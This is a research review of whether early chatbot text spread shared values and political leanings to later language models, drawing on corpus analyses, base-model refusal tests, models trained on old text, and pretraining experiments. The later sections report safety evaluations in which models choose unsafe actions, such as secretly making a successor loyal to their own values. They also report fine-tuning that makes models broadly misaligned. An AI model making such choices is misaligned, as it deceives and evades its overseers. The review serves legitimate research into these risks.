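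Chen and colleagues compared only three models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. For each pair of values, they counted how often a model chose an option reflecting one value over an option reflecting the other. All three models ranked exploration and growth above benevolence and connection, which came last. All three also gave more weight to security in a women's advice forum than in a careers forum. No people answered the same questions, so it is unclear from the study whether the preference for growth is specific to models.

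Researchers disagree about why models from different developers share values. Mazeika et al. and Jotautaitė et al. credit training data, while Huang et al. and Zhang et al. credit alignment, the part of post-training that aims to make models behave well. None of these studies varied the training data or the alignment.

### The conjecture about ChatGPT

The idea that ChatGPT spread its politics to other models appeared early in the literature. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, ten times each in December 2023 and January 2024. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis (left of centre) and −4.2 on the social axis (libertarian). Nearly all of the other tests also put most models left of centre.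 The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as moderate.

Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families and calls the results inconclusive. The models scored near the centre, but random answers do too, and the base models' results were mostly indistinguishable from random ones. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that post-training creates the leaning. About 42 per cent of their responses were unusable, compared with 11 per cent for chat models. Rozado's own reading of the usable base-model responses agreed with the automatic scorer's only 56 per cent of the time.

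In "The Political Preferences of LLMs", David Rozado suggests that ChatGPT's political leaning may have "percolated" to other models whose developers used its answers as fine-tuning data. This is a conjecture about distillation, and he does not suggest that the opinions spread through web text. He doubts that distillation is the full explanation, since it would be surprising if all 24 models he tested had learned from ChatGPT's answers, or had learned enough from them to determine their politics. He also suggests that annotators' instructions and prevailing cultural norms may have had political side effects, or that the leaning may have been latent in the pretraining text and surfaced only when fine-tuning taught the models to answer questions.

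One of his experiments shows how little text the conjectured effect would need. He fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 6.8 million tokens of conservative articles, book excerpts and model-written answers, and its scores on the political tests moved to the right. The training text was about a hundredth the size of OLMo 2's set of example dialogues. However, he chose that text for its politics, whereas a developer might collect ordinary ChatGPT answers.

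Later work confirmed the leaning but did not explain it. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between 150 American policy proposals, and most of the models again clustered closely.

### Political opinion in human text

If the text that people write already leans one way, models could lean the same way even without ChatGPT output in their training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open model families, chosen so that their corpora do not overlap, and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In every dataset, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by factors from 1.66 to 6.29.

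To compare the data with the models, they scored both on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. A dataset's score on an issue is

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing)

Each model responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. It answered each statement 2,160 times, across 72 combinations of wording and instructions.

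| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
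| Example dialogues | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88. The OLMo 3 base model's stances already leaned the same way as those of its post-trained versions, though more weakly. That helps explain Rozado's result, since a weak leaning is easy to miss among unusable answers when a researcher asks each question only a few times.

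The Pile, the most useful row for the claim about early assistants, predates ChatGPT and has the highest ratio of left to right among the pretraining corpora. The leaning therefore existed in human writing first. The two OLMo 3 corpora, which date from the ChatGPT era, have lower ratios. Because their developers filtered them differently, the lower ratios do not show that assistant text made the web less left-leaning, but they also give no sign that it made the web more left-leaning.

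The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it appears. It is based on eight issues, so the interval for the OLMo 3 base model and its main corpus runs from 0.62 to 0.99, and the correlation for Pythia could be zero. The four pretraining corpora also have similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. A model that correlates at 0.92 with its own corpus must therefore correlate at 0.77 or more with a corpus it never saw. The study can show that models resemble written opinion in general, but it cannot tie a model to its own training data. Ceron and colleagues say that the link is an association and that changing the data might not shift a model proportionally.

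Mazeika and colleagues suggested that models have similar values because their training data share documents. The corpora Ceron and colleagues studied share almost no documents but express nearly the same balance of opinion, so two developers could collect entirely separate text and still produce models with similar politics.

Assistant text could have more influence in the fine-tuning data, which is the most one-sided in the table. Only 2.6 per cent of its documents take a side, but among those, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by more than six to one. If earlier assistants wrote many of those dialogues, some of the lean may come from them. Ceron and colleagues did not separate the dialogues by author.

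### What wording and format do to similarity

Measured agreement between models depends on the wording of the questions, the order of the options and the format, which make agreement look lower than it is in some cases and higher in others.

Random variation in answers hides it. If reliability is the share of the variation in a model's scores that would repeat in a second test, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

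Some of the convergence with scale could come from more reliable measurement of values that were equally similar at every scale. If two small models' values correlate at 0.9 but their scores have a reliability of 0.5, the scores will correlate at 0.45. For two large models with the same true correlation and a reliability of 0.95, the scores will correlate at about 0.86. Small models in *Utility Engineering* did give less decisive and more contradictory answers, although fitting each utility to many comparisons removes part of the noise.

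Shared answering habits have the opposite effect, since two models that both default to "A" would seem to share opinions. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever option carried that letter, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference in a format that does not allow it. Averaging over both option orders corrects for this by turning such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predicted unseen choices better. Option order seems to matter less in longer dilemmas, where 92.5 per cent of choices stayed the same when Chen and colleagues reversed the two options.

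Changing a test's format can reverse a model's preference. Jotautaitė and colleagues also presented their actions singly, in pairs and in threes. GPT-4o seldom chose the sanctity option from a list but agreed with it fairly often when it was the only action. Llama 3 70B often picked authority from a list but rejected it on its own. Results for GPT-4o also differ between studies. It favours care among the moral foundations but puts benevolence and connection last in Reddit dilemmas. The two categories differ, since connection in an advice forum often means staying in a troubled relationship, but a researcher who ran only one of these tests would describe GPT-4o's values quite differently from one who ran only the other.

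Huang and colleagues measured the gap between methods by giving the ten models a standard questionnaire about Schwartz's values as well as the dilemmas. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with their own dilemma choices at only 0.32, and the participants' at 0.41. A model's two profiles thus resemble each other far less than the profiles of different companies' models do on either test. High agreement between models on a single test may reflect the test as much as anything stable in the models.

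A model's preferences also depend on its deployment context. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed long software logs before the question, but the rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied the context in which a company might deploy a model, and preferences changed far more than under paraphrasing or reordering. Broad rankings of 50 outcomes mostly stayed the same, but rankings within subjective categories changed, as did exchange rates, meaning how much of one good a model would give up for another.

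Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. No developer would choose such a ratio, so finding it in another company's model would be a strong sign of copying. But exchange rates like this are among the least stable things to measure, which makes them hard to use for tracing values from one model to the next.

### What a correlation of 0.8 can mean

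Suppose that a perfect test existed and that two companies' models correlated at 0.8. The figure would still not show where the agreement came from. Write model i's utilities across many questions, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as a sum of four parts:

uᵢ = H + A + N + Dᵢ

H comes from human text, A from early assistants' text and N from norms that all developers apply in post-training. These three are the same for every model, and Dᵢ is specific to one developer. If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances h, a, n and d add up to 1, and the correlation between any two models is

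r = h + a + n = 1 − d

A correlation of 0.8 therefore sets the developer-specific share at 0.2 but does not determine how the other 0.8 is divided. The hypothetical cases below all produce this correlation.

| Case | Human text (h) | Early assistants (a) | Shared norms (n) | Developer-specific (d) | Correlation between two models | Correlation with average human opinion | Correlation with the early assistant |
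|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant share | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Moderate assistant share | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Dominant assistant share | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

The last two columns give the expected results of two further measurements. The first is a model's correlation with average human opinion, which is √h if H is that average. The second is a later model's correlation with an early assistant. This is h + n + √(a(1 − h − n)), assuming that the early assistant has the same H and N as later models, that the rest of its values are peculiar to it, and that A is a weaker copy of that peculiar part. Comparing later models with an early assistant, one of the tests proposed at the start, would therefore separate the first case from the other two. But the correlation barely changes as the inherited share grows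 from 0.2 to 0.6, so the comparison could detect inheritance but not measure how large it is.

Huang and colleagues' comparison with people comes closest to providing a measured value for the table. On the questionnaire, the average model correlated with the average participant at 0.91, which implies a human share of about 0.83. With only ten values, the correlation could lie anywhere from 0.66 to 0.98, and the share from 0.43 to 0.96. The figure for the dilemmas was 0.99, which leaves almost no room for other influences. Both figures probably overstate the role of human text, because the people who rate responses and write rules in post-training will also have norms that resemble average opinion.

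The sources of shared values also overlap. ChatGPT learned from human text and from OpenAI's post-training, so its answers repeat common human opinions and company norms along with its own peculiarities. A later model may learn to be even-handed about abortion from ChatGPT's transcripts and again from its own developer's raters. Either source would have been enough alone, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

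Zhang and colleagues' data could provide all three correlations, since they place GPT-3.5 Turbo, 105 other models and a large human sample on one scale. If later models were no closer to GPT-3.5 Turbo than to one another, it would be hard to argue that they inherited a large share of their common values.

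## Models trained before and after ChatGPT

Comparing finished assistants with GPT-3.5 Turbo cannot show whether they learned a trait from the web or in post-training. Base models allow a cleaner comparison because they have had no post-training. If assistant text on the web affects models, a base model whose corpus ends before November 2022 should behave less like an assistant than one whose corpus ends later. Researchers have compared such models mostly on refusals and instruction following, and hardly at all on values.

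### Refusals in base models

In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B) and to the chat model made from each. They formatted each request as a dialogue so that the base model would continue it with the assistant's reply. A reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the requests and the chat models 90 per cent.

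Post-training therefore strengthens base models' existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. LLaMA 1 helps test whether this tendency depends on text from ChatGPT, because all its web text predates ChatGPT's release. It refused about half of the harmful requests. The three base models averaged 48 per cent, so the two with later training data must have averaged slightly under half, no more than LLaMA 1.

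The later base models often worded their refusals as a chat assistant would, while LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and it frequently claimed that it did not understand the request or could not do it. The researchers say the difference could come from ChatGPT transcripts that leaked into the later models' pretraining data, from newer pretraining methods, or from LLaMA 1 being a weaker model, which sometimes just repeats the instruction.

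The comparison could easily miss a real effect on the refusal rate. With 100 requests per model, the difference between two rates near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. In the persona account, a base model's refusal rate depends on which characters the prompt suggests:

P(refusal) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(refusal | character)

Suppose that a model trained without any chatbot text treats the label "Assistant" as a conscientious helper 60 per cent of the time and a careless one 40 per cent. If the conscientious helper refuses 70 per cent of harmful requests and the careless one 20 per cent, the model refuses 50 per cent. Now suppose that chatbot transcripts enter the corpus, and the model gives a 30 per cent probability to a chatbot that refuses 90 per cent of such requests, with the two helpers sharing the rest in the same ratio as before. The refusal rate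 rises to 62 per cent. In this invented case, the text of early assistants has a large influence on the model's prediction of who is speaking, but the change in its refusals is smaller than the margin of error.

### Objections to the refusal result

Readers of the experiment pointed out that the prompt names an "assistant", and that writers usually describe assistants as careful. One remarked that a base model would probably write a "henchman" with fewer scruples. A follow-up test on Pythia 12B supports this. Pythia's training data end in September 2020, according to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). The model refused 13 per cent of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers, and all of them when the prompt also described a helpful, detailed and polite assistant. Many of these refusals were claims of incompetence, and people often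 write things like "Sorry, I don't know how to do that" online. Counting refusals by their opening phrases cannot distinguish such claims from moral objections.

Describing the speaker thus changed Pythia's refusal rate by 87 points, even though its corpus contained no ChatGPT text. Human writing is evidently enough to teach a model that polite assistants refuse some requests. Refusal rates that depend so much on the prompt are also hard to compare between models.

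Another objection is that the later models may refuse harmful requests for reasons other than ChatGPT text in their pretraining data. According to the technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, Alibaba used Qwen models to write some of the pretraining data and mixed in instruction data, as it had for earlier Qwen models. The Qwen 1.5 "base" model may therefore have already been trained on answering requests. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content, and removing examples of people going along with harmful requests could make refusals more likely. The commenter who raised these points initially thought filtering explained Gemma's refusals better than ChatGPT text did, but later withdrew the comment because LLaMA 1 also refuses.

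### Following instructions with little tuning

Assistants also answer questions, which base models often fail to do. If later base models learned this from ChatGPT transcripts, they should need less post-training than earlier ones.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned two base models on about a thousand answers with the instructions removed. This training teaches a model what an assistant's answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which question. A language model then compared each model's answers with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model, with a 50 per cent win rate meaning equal quality. The researchers also measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer to an instruction than to a good answer to a different instruction.

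| Measurement | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B (February 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate with no tuning | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Win rate after training on answers alone | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Correct answer ranked higher, base model | 80.4% | 74.5% |
| Correct answer ranked higher, instruction-tuned model | 77.4% | 74.3% |

The base models could match answers to instructions about as well as the tuned ones. They rarely wrote matching answers on their own because other continuations were more likely. Even cruder changes helped. Llama 2 won 23.7 per cent of comparisons after training only on poems, and 24.4 per cent with three hand-written rules and no further training. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

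Hewitt and colleagues worried that developers might have included instruction data in pretraining. OLMo's developers had not done so on purpose, but the researchers had no such guarantee for Llama 2. The two models also allow a rough comparison by date. Llama 2's training text ends in September 2022, so it cannot have learned from ChatGPT, while OLMo's corpus could contain stray ChatGPT answers. The two responded almost equally well to the tuning. Instruction data in Llama 2's corpus and ChatGPT text in OLMo's could have separately produced the same ability, but the simpler explanation is that both learned it from human writing.

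In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) repeated the experiment with newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Human raters found about 95 per cent of the untuned models' answers unacceptable. After training on answers alone, 84 to 92 per cent were acceptable when people had written the training answers, and 96 to 97 per cent when GPT-4 had written them. An and colleagues suggest that models learn how questions and answers go together from sources such as Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that is common in pretraining data. Every model they tested came out after ChatGPT, so their results alone cannot rule out assistant text as a source.

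### The helpful character in base models

*The Assistant Axis* showed that base models steered towards the Assistant describe themselves as helpful people. To find the direction for steering, the researchers had post-trained models play hundreds of roles, such as a bard or a consultant, and recorded the models' internal activity. The direction is the average activity when the model answered as itself minus the average across those roles.

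The researchers added the direction to the activity of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them continue openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations per opening at each strength of the intervention. As the strength increased, the speakers more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and as friendly, kind and helpful. They less often mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the direction mainly comes from helpful human characters already present in the base models.

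Although both models' training data could include chatbot transcripts, the direction still evoked people. The openings partly explain this, since a speaker who says "My job is to" is usually a person with a job. *The Assistant Axis* also reports that the main ways characters differ were nearly identical in Gemma's base and post-trained versions. But the researchers measured the base version on text that the post-trained one had written, which may have made the two versions look more alike. Nobody has run the same test on a base model whose training data predates ChatGPT, such as LLaMA 1 or Pythia.

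*Story Imprinting* fine-tuned base models on stories in which characters with different temperaments had distinctive habits, then used a few example exchanges to set up a persona. A helpful persona picked up mostly the habits of helpful characters, while a sarcastic persona picked up more from the dismissive ones. A base model can therefore fill in a helpful speaker's traits from similar people in its training text. If that text includes ChatGPT transcripts, the model should draw on those too.

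Some of an assistant's character seems to need post-training, regardless of when its pretraining data was collected. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating text themselves, but base models cannot.

### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models on text written long before chatbots existed. The largest of these models is talkie, whose corpus ends in 1930. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds models trained on Polish text from before 1918. However, most of these projects use modern assistants in post-training. *Introducing talkie* reports that a 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles" after preference optimization with Claude as the judge, a chatbot habit it could not have learned from its pretraining text.

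Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this influence in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. For post-training, they took answers from books of the same period and rejected any answer containing a word not in its source passage, apart from a short list of common function words. Claude Opus wrote instructions for a thousand of these answers. The researchers then trained their own base model to write instructions for about 288,000 more.

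The resulting models follow instructions. Luo and colleagues compared them with GPT-1900, another old-text model, which its developer had fine-tuned on answers that a modern assistant wrote freely. A language model judged the answers to 376 requests that would have made sense before 1913. It chose TypewriterLM's answers 46.5 per cent of the time after tuning on the small set and 42 per cent after tuning on the large one. The first figure is within the margin of error of an even result. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, which may have hidden some of the benefit of modern answers. Still, a model can learn to respond to requests with no assistant text in its pretraining corpus and almost none in the answers it is fine-tuned on.

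It is difficult to keep text written after the cutoff date out of a corpus. Talkie's developers filtered its corpus for anachronisms, yet the model still picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that leak to a long-running serial that the library catalogue dated by its first volume. They tested for leaks by asking about events after each model's cutoff, and the models answered fewer than 1 per cent of the questions correctly. They warn that later social values may also have leaked, and that these are hard to detect because values can't be checked against a date.

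Old-text models could show which values a model learns from human writing alone, but their sources and the wording of tests could distort the results. Nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from books in Harvard's library collections, which are a narrow sample of what people thought. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models speak from a historical viewpoint, warns that a model of old texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while a modern Qwen model's fell from 66 to 54 per cent. The wording of a modern values survey might therefore put an old-text model at a disadvantage, whatever its values.

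Asking a current model to answer as if it were an earlier year doesn't solve this. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared six models' predictions with survey answers from different years and found that the predictions stayed close together even where public attitudes had changed. The predictions differed most from the survey answers on topics including politics and economics.

### Comparing values by cutoff date

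The study by Ceron and colleagues, which includes Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3, comes closest to comparing political values by corpus age. The base models with later corpora showed somewhat clearer stances. Pythia showed no statistically significant stance on four of the eight policy issues, compared with two each for Falcon 2 and the OLMo 3 base model. Pythia also leaned slightly towards restricting migration, unlike the other models.

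This is weak evidence that assistant text pushed later models towards a shared position, because Pythia gave many unusable answers and its answers did not match its training corpus, which leans against restricting migration. All the corpora lean the same way on every issue, but the older Pile and RefinedWeb differ from OLMo 3's corpora in the strength of their leanings on foreign and economic policy. Ceron and colleagues attribute this difference to heavier filtering of the newer corpora.

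Scale could produce the same pattern. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that earlier chat models such as Llama 2 7B often gave middling probabilities to each action in a moral dilemma, while larger and newer models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.1 mostly gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Since noise in the answers lowers measured agreement, two recent models can appear to agree more than two early ones. The researchers think preference optimization probably explains why OpenAI's and Anthropic's models answer so firmly. That explanation would not apply to base models, but firmness also grew with size within open model families. An and colleagues found a similar effect of scale on instruction following. After training on answers alone, 90 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's answers were acceptable, compared with 84 per cent for the 2B version, which had seen a quarter as much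 pretraining text.

Corpora have changed in other ways since 2022. Developers filter more heavily, often using an assistant to grade documents, and several add large amounts of synthetic text. A larger share of code could also make a base model more assistant-like, even without chatbot transcripts, because a comment in a program often describes a task that the lines below it carry out, much like a request and its answer. The training data of Talkie and its modern twin differ in code, subject matter and text quality as well as in date. Their developers have compared the two models on knowledge, arithmetic and programming, but have not reported how their values differ.

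The best available material for a comparison is a set of small models that differ mainly in cutoff year. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists ChronoGPT, with a model for every year from 1999 to 2024, and Luo and colleagues cite other yearly families. Researchers built them mainly for finance, where a model that has already read about a market crash cannot give a fair test of forecasting. Nobody appears to have published their answers to moral or political questions. If someone did, a simple model of the results would be

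v = α + βt + γs

where v is a model's similarity to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a values test, t is its cutoff year, and s is the share of assistant text in its corpus. Since s is close to zero before 2023, the earlier models would give estimates of α and β, which capture gradual changes in human writing. The effect of assistant text is γ. Because AI text spread gradually, the series should bend after 2022 and not jump.

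In the ChronoGPT series, only the 2023 and 2024 models could have been trained on much assistant text, so the estimate of γ would rest on two models. The amount might also be small. If a corpus gave equal weight to each of the 26 years and 35 per cent of the text from the last two was AI-generated, AI-generated text would make up under 3 per cent of the corpus, and chatbot transcripts only a fraction of that. Models with cutoffs in 2025 and 2026 would give a stronger test.

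## Pretraining experiments with text about AI assistants

Models with different cutoff dates differ in many ways besides the amount of assistant text in their corpora. Researchers who train their own models can change some of the text and keep everything else fixed. Several groups did this in 2026, but they added text written to convey particular values or traits, not ordinary ChatGPT transcripts. Their results are therefore better evidence that pretraining text can shift a model's values than that assistant text that enters a corpus by accident does so.

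Tice et al. and Minder et al. trained models from scratch. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) instead further trained an existing model on documents that link animal welfare to good results in fields such as farming and town planning. They chose animal welfare partly because developers pay it little attention, which makes the effect of added text easier to see. *Story Imprinting* is mainly a fine-tuning study of finished assistants, but it has the clearest evidence on which speakers in a text influence a model most.

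| Study | Added text | Amount | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices | 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the total | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch |
| Minder and colleagues | First-person moral reflections inserted into web documents | 2.7 billion tokens, about 0.55% | 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Reports, memos and articles favourable to animal welfare | About 3,000 documents | Llama 3.1 8B, after its original training |
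| *Story Imprinting* | Stories about human characters with particular traits | 4,000 to 8,000 stories | Mainly GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6, as finished assistants |

### AI systems that behave well or badly

Tice and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. They trained one model on this text unaltered. For another, they removed every document that a keyword filter linked to AI, about 9 per cent of the total, and filled the gap with repeats of the remaining text. They trained the other two on the unaltered text plus the model-written documents, using documents in which the AI systems chose safe actions for one model and documents in which they chose unsafe actions for the other.

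The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a safe and an unsafe action. In one, the model must design its successor, and the unsafe action is to make the successor secretly loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from AI safety articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters. For each of the 2,671 questions not based on textbooks, Tice and colleagues added about 2,800 documents of each type covering the question's scenario. They generated no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, to see whether the effect would spread to them.

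The table shows how often each model chose the unsafe action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. The last two columns give the rates after all the models went through identical post-training, measured with a prompt that began "You are an AI assistant". Adding "helpful, honest, and harmless" to that prompt lowered the rates by another three to eight points.

| Text about AI | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
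|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Bad examples added only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Good examples added only at the very end | 1% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

In the base models, good examples added throughout training had a much larger effect than an equal amount of bad examples. On the article questions, the bad examples multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, while the good examples divided them by about 8. One possible reason is that the web already contains many stories about dangerous machines and few about AI systems that handle a crisis well. For illustration, if 1 per cent of a corpus were about badly behaved AI and 0.1 per cent about well-behaved AI,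 adding another 1 per cent of each would double the amount of the first and multiply the second by eleven. This cannot be the whole explanation, because bad examples had a large effect when they came at the end of training.

The filter removed documents that named AI companies or used terms such as "large language model", so the fall from 45 to 31 per cent measures the effect of removing text about AI. An unlabelled ChatGPT answer about gardening would have passed the filter.

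### How far the effects spread

Good examples cut unsafe choices on the textbook questions from 40 to 6 per cent, although no document covered those scenarios. This is fairly limited generalization, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about similar risks. On an 8,000-question personality test, the added documents hardly changed the base models' scores for traits such as agreeableness and extraversion. The model with good examples scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models on these traits.

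Tice and colleagues tested public-domain novels rewritten to include a reliable AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. These novels contained more tokens than the targeted documents used at the same stage, but they reduced unsafe choices far less. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. They also say that the targeted documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test.

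Minder and colleagues found that adding reflections to pretraining data changed models' choices even in moral dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted. They had a Qwen model write reflections, averaging 53 tokens, on every document that a classifier rated harmful and on an equal amount of harmless text, together about a tenth of the documents in the corpus. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. Models that had read reflections from the start of pretraining prioritised truthfulness and justice, while the others favoured learning and creativity. The models that had read reflections from the start also chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained on the plain text.

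In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the advantage on these dilemmas was only about 2 points. Minder and colleagues infer that small experiments may underestimate what pretraining text can do. They compared only two sizes, however, and the larger model was also trained on more text.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested whether concern for animals would extend to people. Their documents never mentioned human welfare, but the model trained on them showed more compassion towards humans than one trained on documents about urban density. The result held after further training on ordinary dialogues, but the test had only 15 questions and both models often lapsed into gibberish.

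*Story Imprinting* shows that a model can infer a preference that no one states. The researchers wrote stories in which a character's body language implied that they liked or disliked spreadsheets, but the character gave good advice about them either way. After training on the "likes" stories, Kimi K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 66 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent after the "dislikes" stories. Its interest in logic puzzles, which appeared in neither set of stories, moved in the same direction.

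Models also seem to pick up a character's habits more readily when the character resembles an assistant. In another set of stories, helpful characters began talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters began talking about crows. After training, Kimi K2.6 showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. The researchers swapped the habits in half of the runs, so the gap does not come from the bee habit being easier to learn.

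Moral opinions followed a similar pattern. In one setup, characters with sweatshirts and mugs from elite universities argued for protecting future generations, while characters from less prestigious universities argued for helping people alive today. GPT-4.1 then gave future-focused answers to 55 per cent of open questions, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers assigned the universities at random and 21 per cent when the elite characters argued for helping people alive today. If pretraining works the same way, a ChatGPT transcript should influence a model more than a forum post of the same length, because few speakers in a corpus resemble an AI assistant as closely as ChatGPT does.

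### Early or late exposure

AI-written pages occur throughout a web crawl, so a model normally reads them throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that text added late had the greatest effect on base models. Adding examples of good AI behaviour only in the last 1 per cent of training nearly eliminated unsafe choices, with an eleventh of the text used in the main experiment. After post-training, however, the model that had read good examples throughout was slightly safer than the one that read them only at the end.

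Minder and colleagues made a more exact comparison by giving one model the reflections from the start and another the same reflections only in midtraining. The model that got them in midtraining resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers at least as well as the other. But it ranked values similarly to the model with no reflections and did no better on the dilemmas.

Together, these results suggest that text shown late in pretraining changes behaviour efficiently, while values may need longer exposure. The order in which a developer presents training data therefore affects how much influence assistant text has. If the filters that select high-quality text for the final stage favour fluent AI writing, the model sees that writing when it has the most immediate influence.

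### How much post-training overwrites

Tice and colleagues post-trained their models on 2.15 million example dialogues and about 270,000 preference pairs. Before post-training, the model pretrained with good examples was 36 points safer than the baseline on the article questions. Afterwards it was 29 points safer, so about four-fifths of the gap remained. With other wordings of the prompt, between 60 and 75 per cent remained.

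The safety dialogues used by Tice and colleagues mostly covered misuse, such as toxic requests, and seldom dealt with AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Post-training aimed at those risks might have closed more of the gap. The post-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models, which had none of the added documents, chose the unsafe action 13 and 14 per cent of the time on the same test, about as rarely as the model with good examples. OLMo 3's developers used largely those same dialogues, but they also used reinforcement learning and a different pretraining corpus. Other training choices can evidently matter as much as adding targeted documents that make up 1 per cent of the text.

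The model trained with bad examples throughout was less safe than the baseline before post-training. After post-training it was unexpectedly safer than the baseline, and also safer than the model whose corpus contained little discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train away from a behaviour it has seen often. The bad examples also explained why the AI had rejected the safe option, so the model may have learned what both choices look like.

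That explanation is incomplete. The unsafe rate had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, while the model was still training on the same kind of document, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why. Adding bad examples only at the end left the model less safe than the baseline after post-training. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. For the claim about early assistants, the result means that a shift in a base model's values does not reliably predict even the direction of the shift in the finished assistant.

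According to Tice and colleagues, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies learned in pretraining, an effect called alignment elasticity. Tice and colleagues tested for this effect by fine-tuning their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. If post-training had only hidden the earlier tendencies, the unsafe rates should have drifted back towards those of the base models, but they stayed close to their post-training levels.

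Pretraining did not protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. All four main models, including the one pretrained on good examples, became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations.

Minder and colleagues also found that differences from pretraining lasted through later training. The models with early reflections kept their lead on values when the share of safety examples in post-training varied from 0 to 60 per cent. Further fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened every model's values but did not remove that lead.

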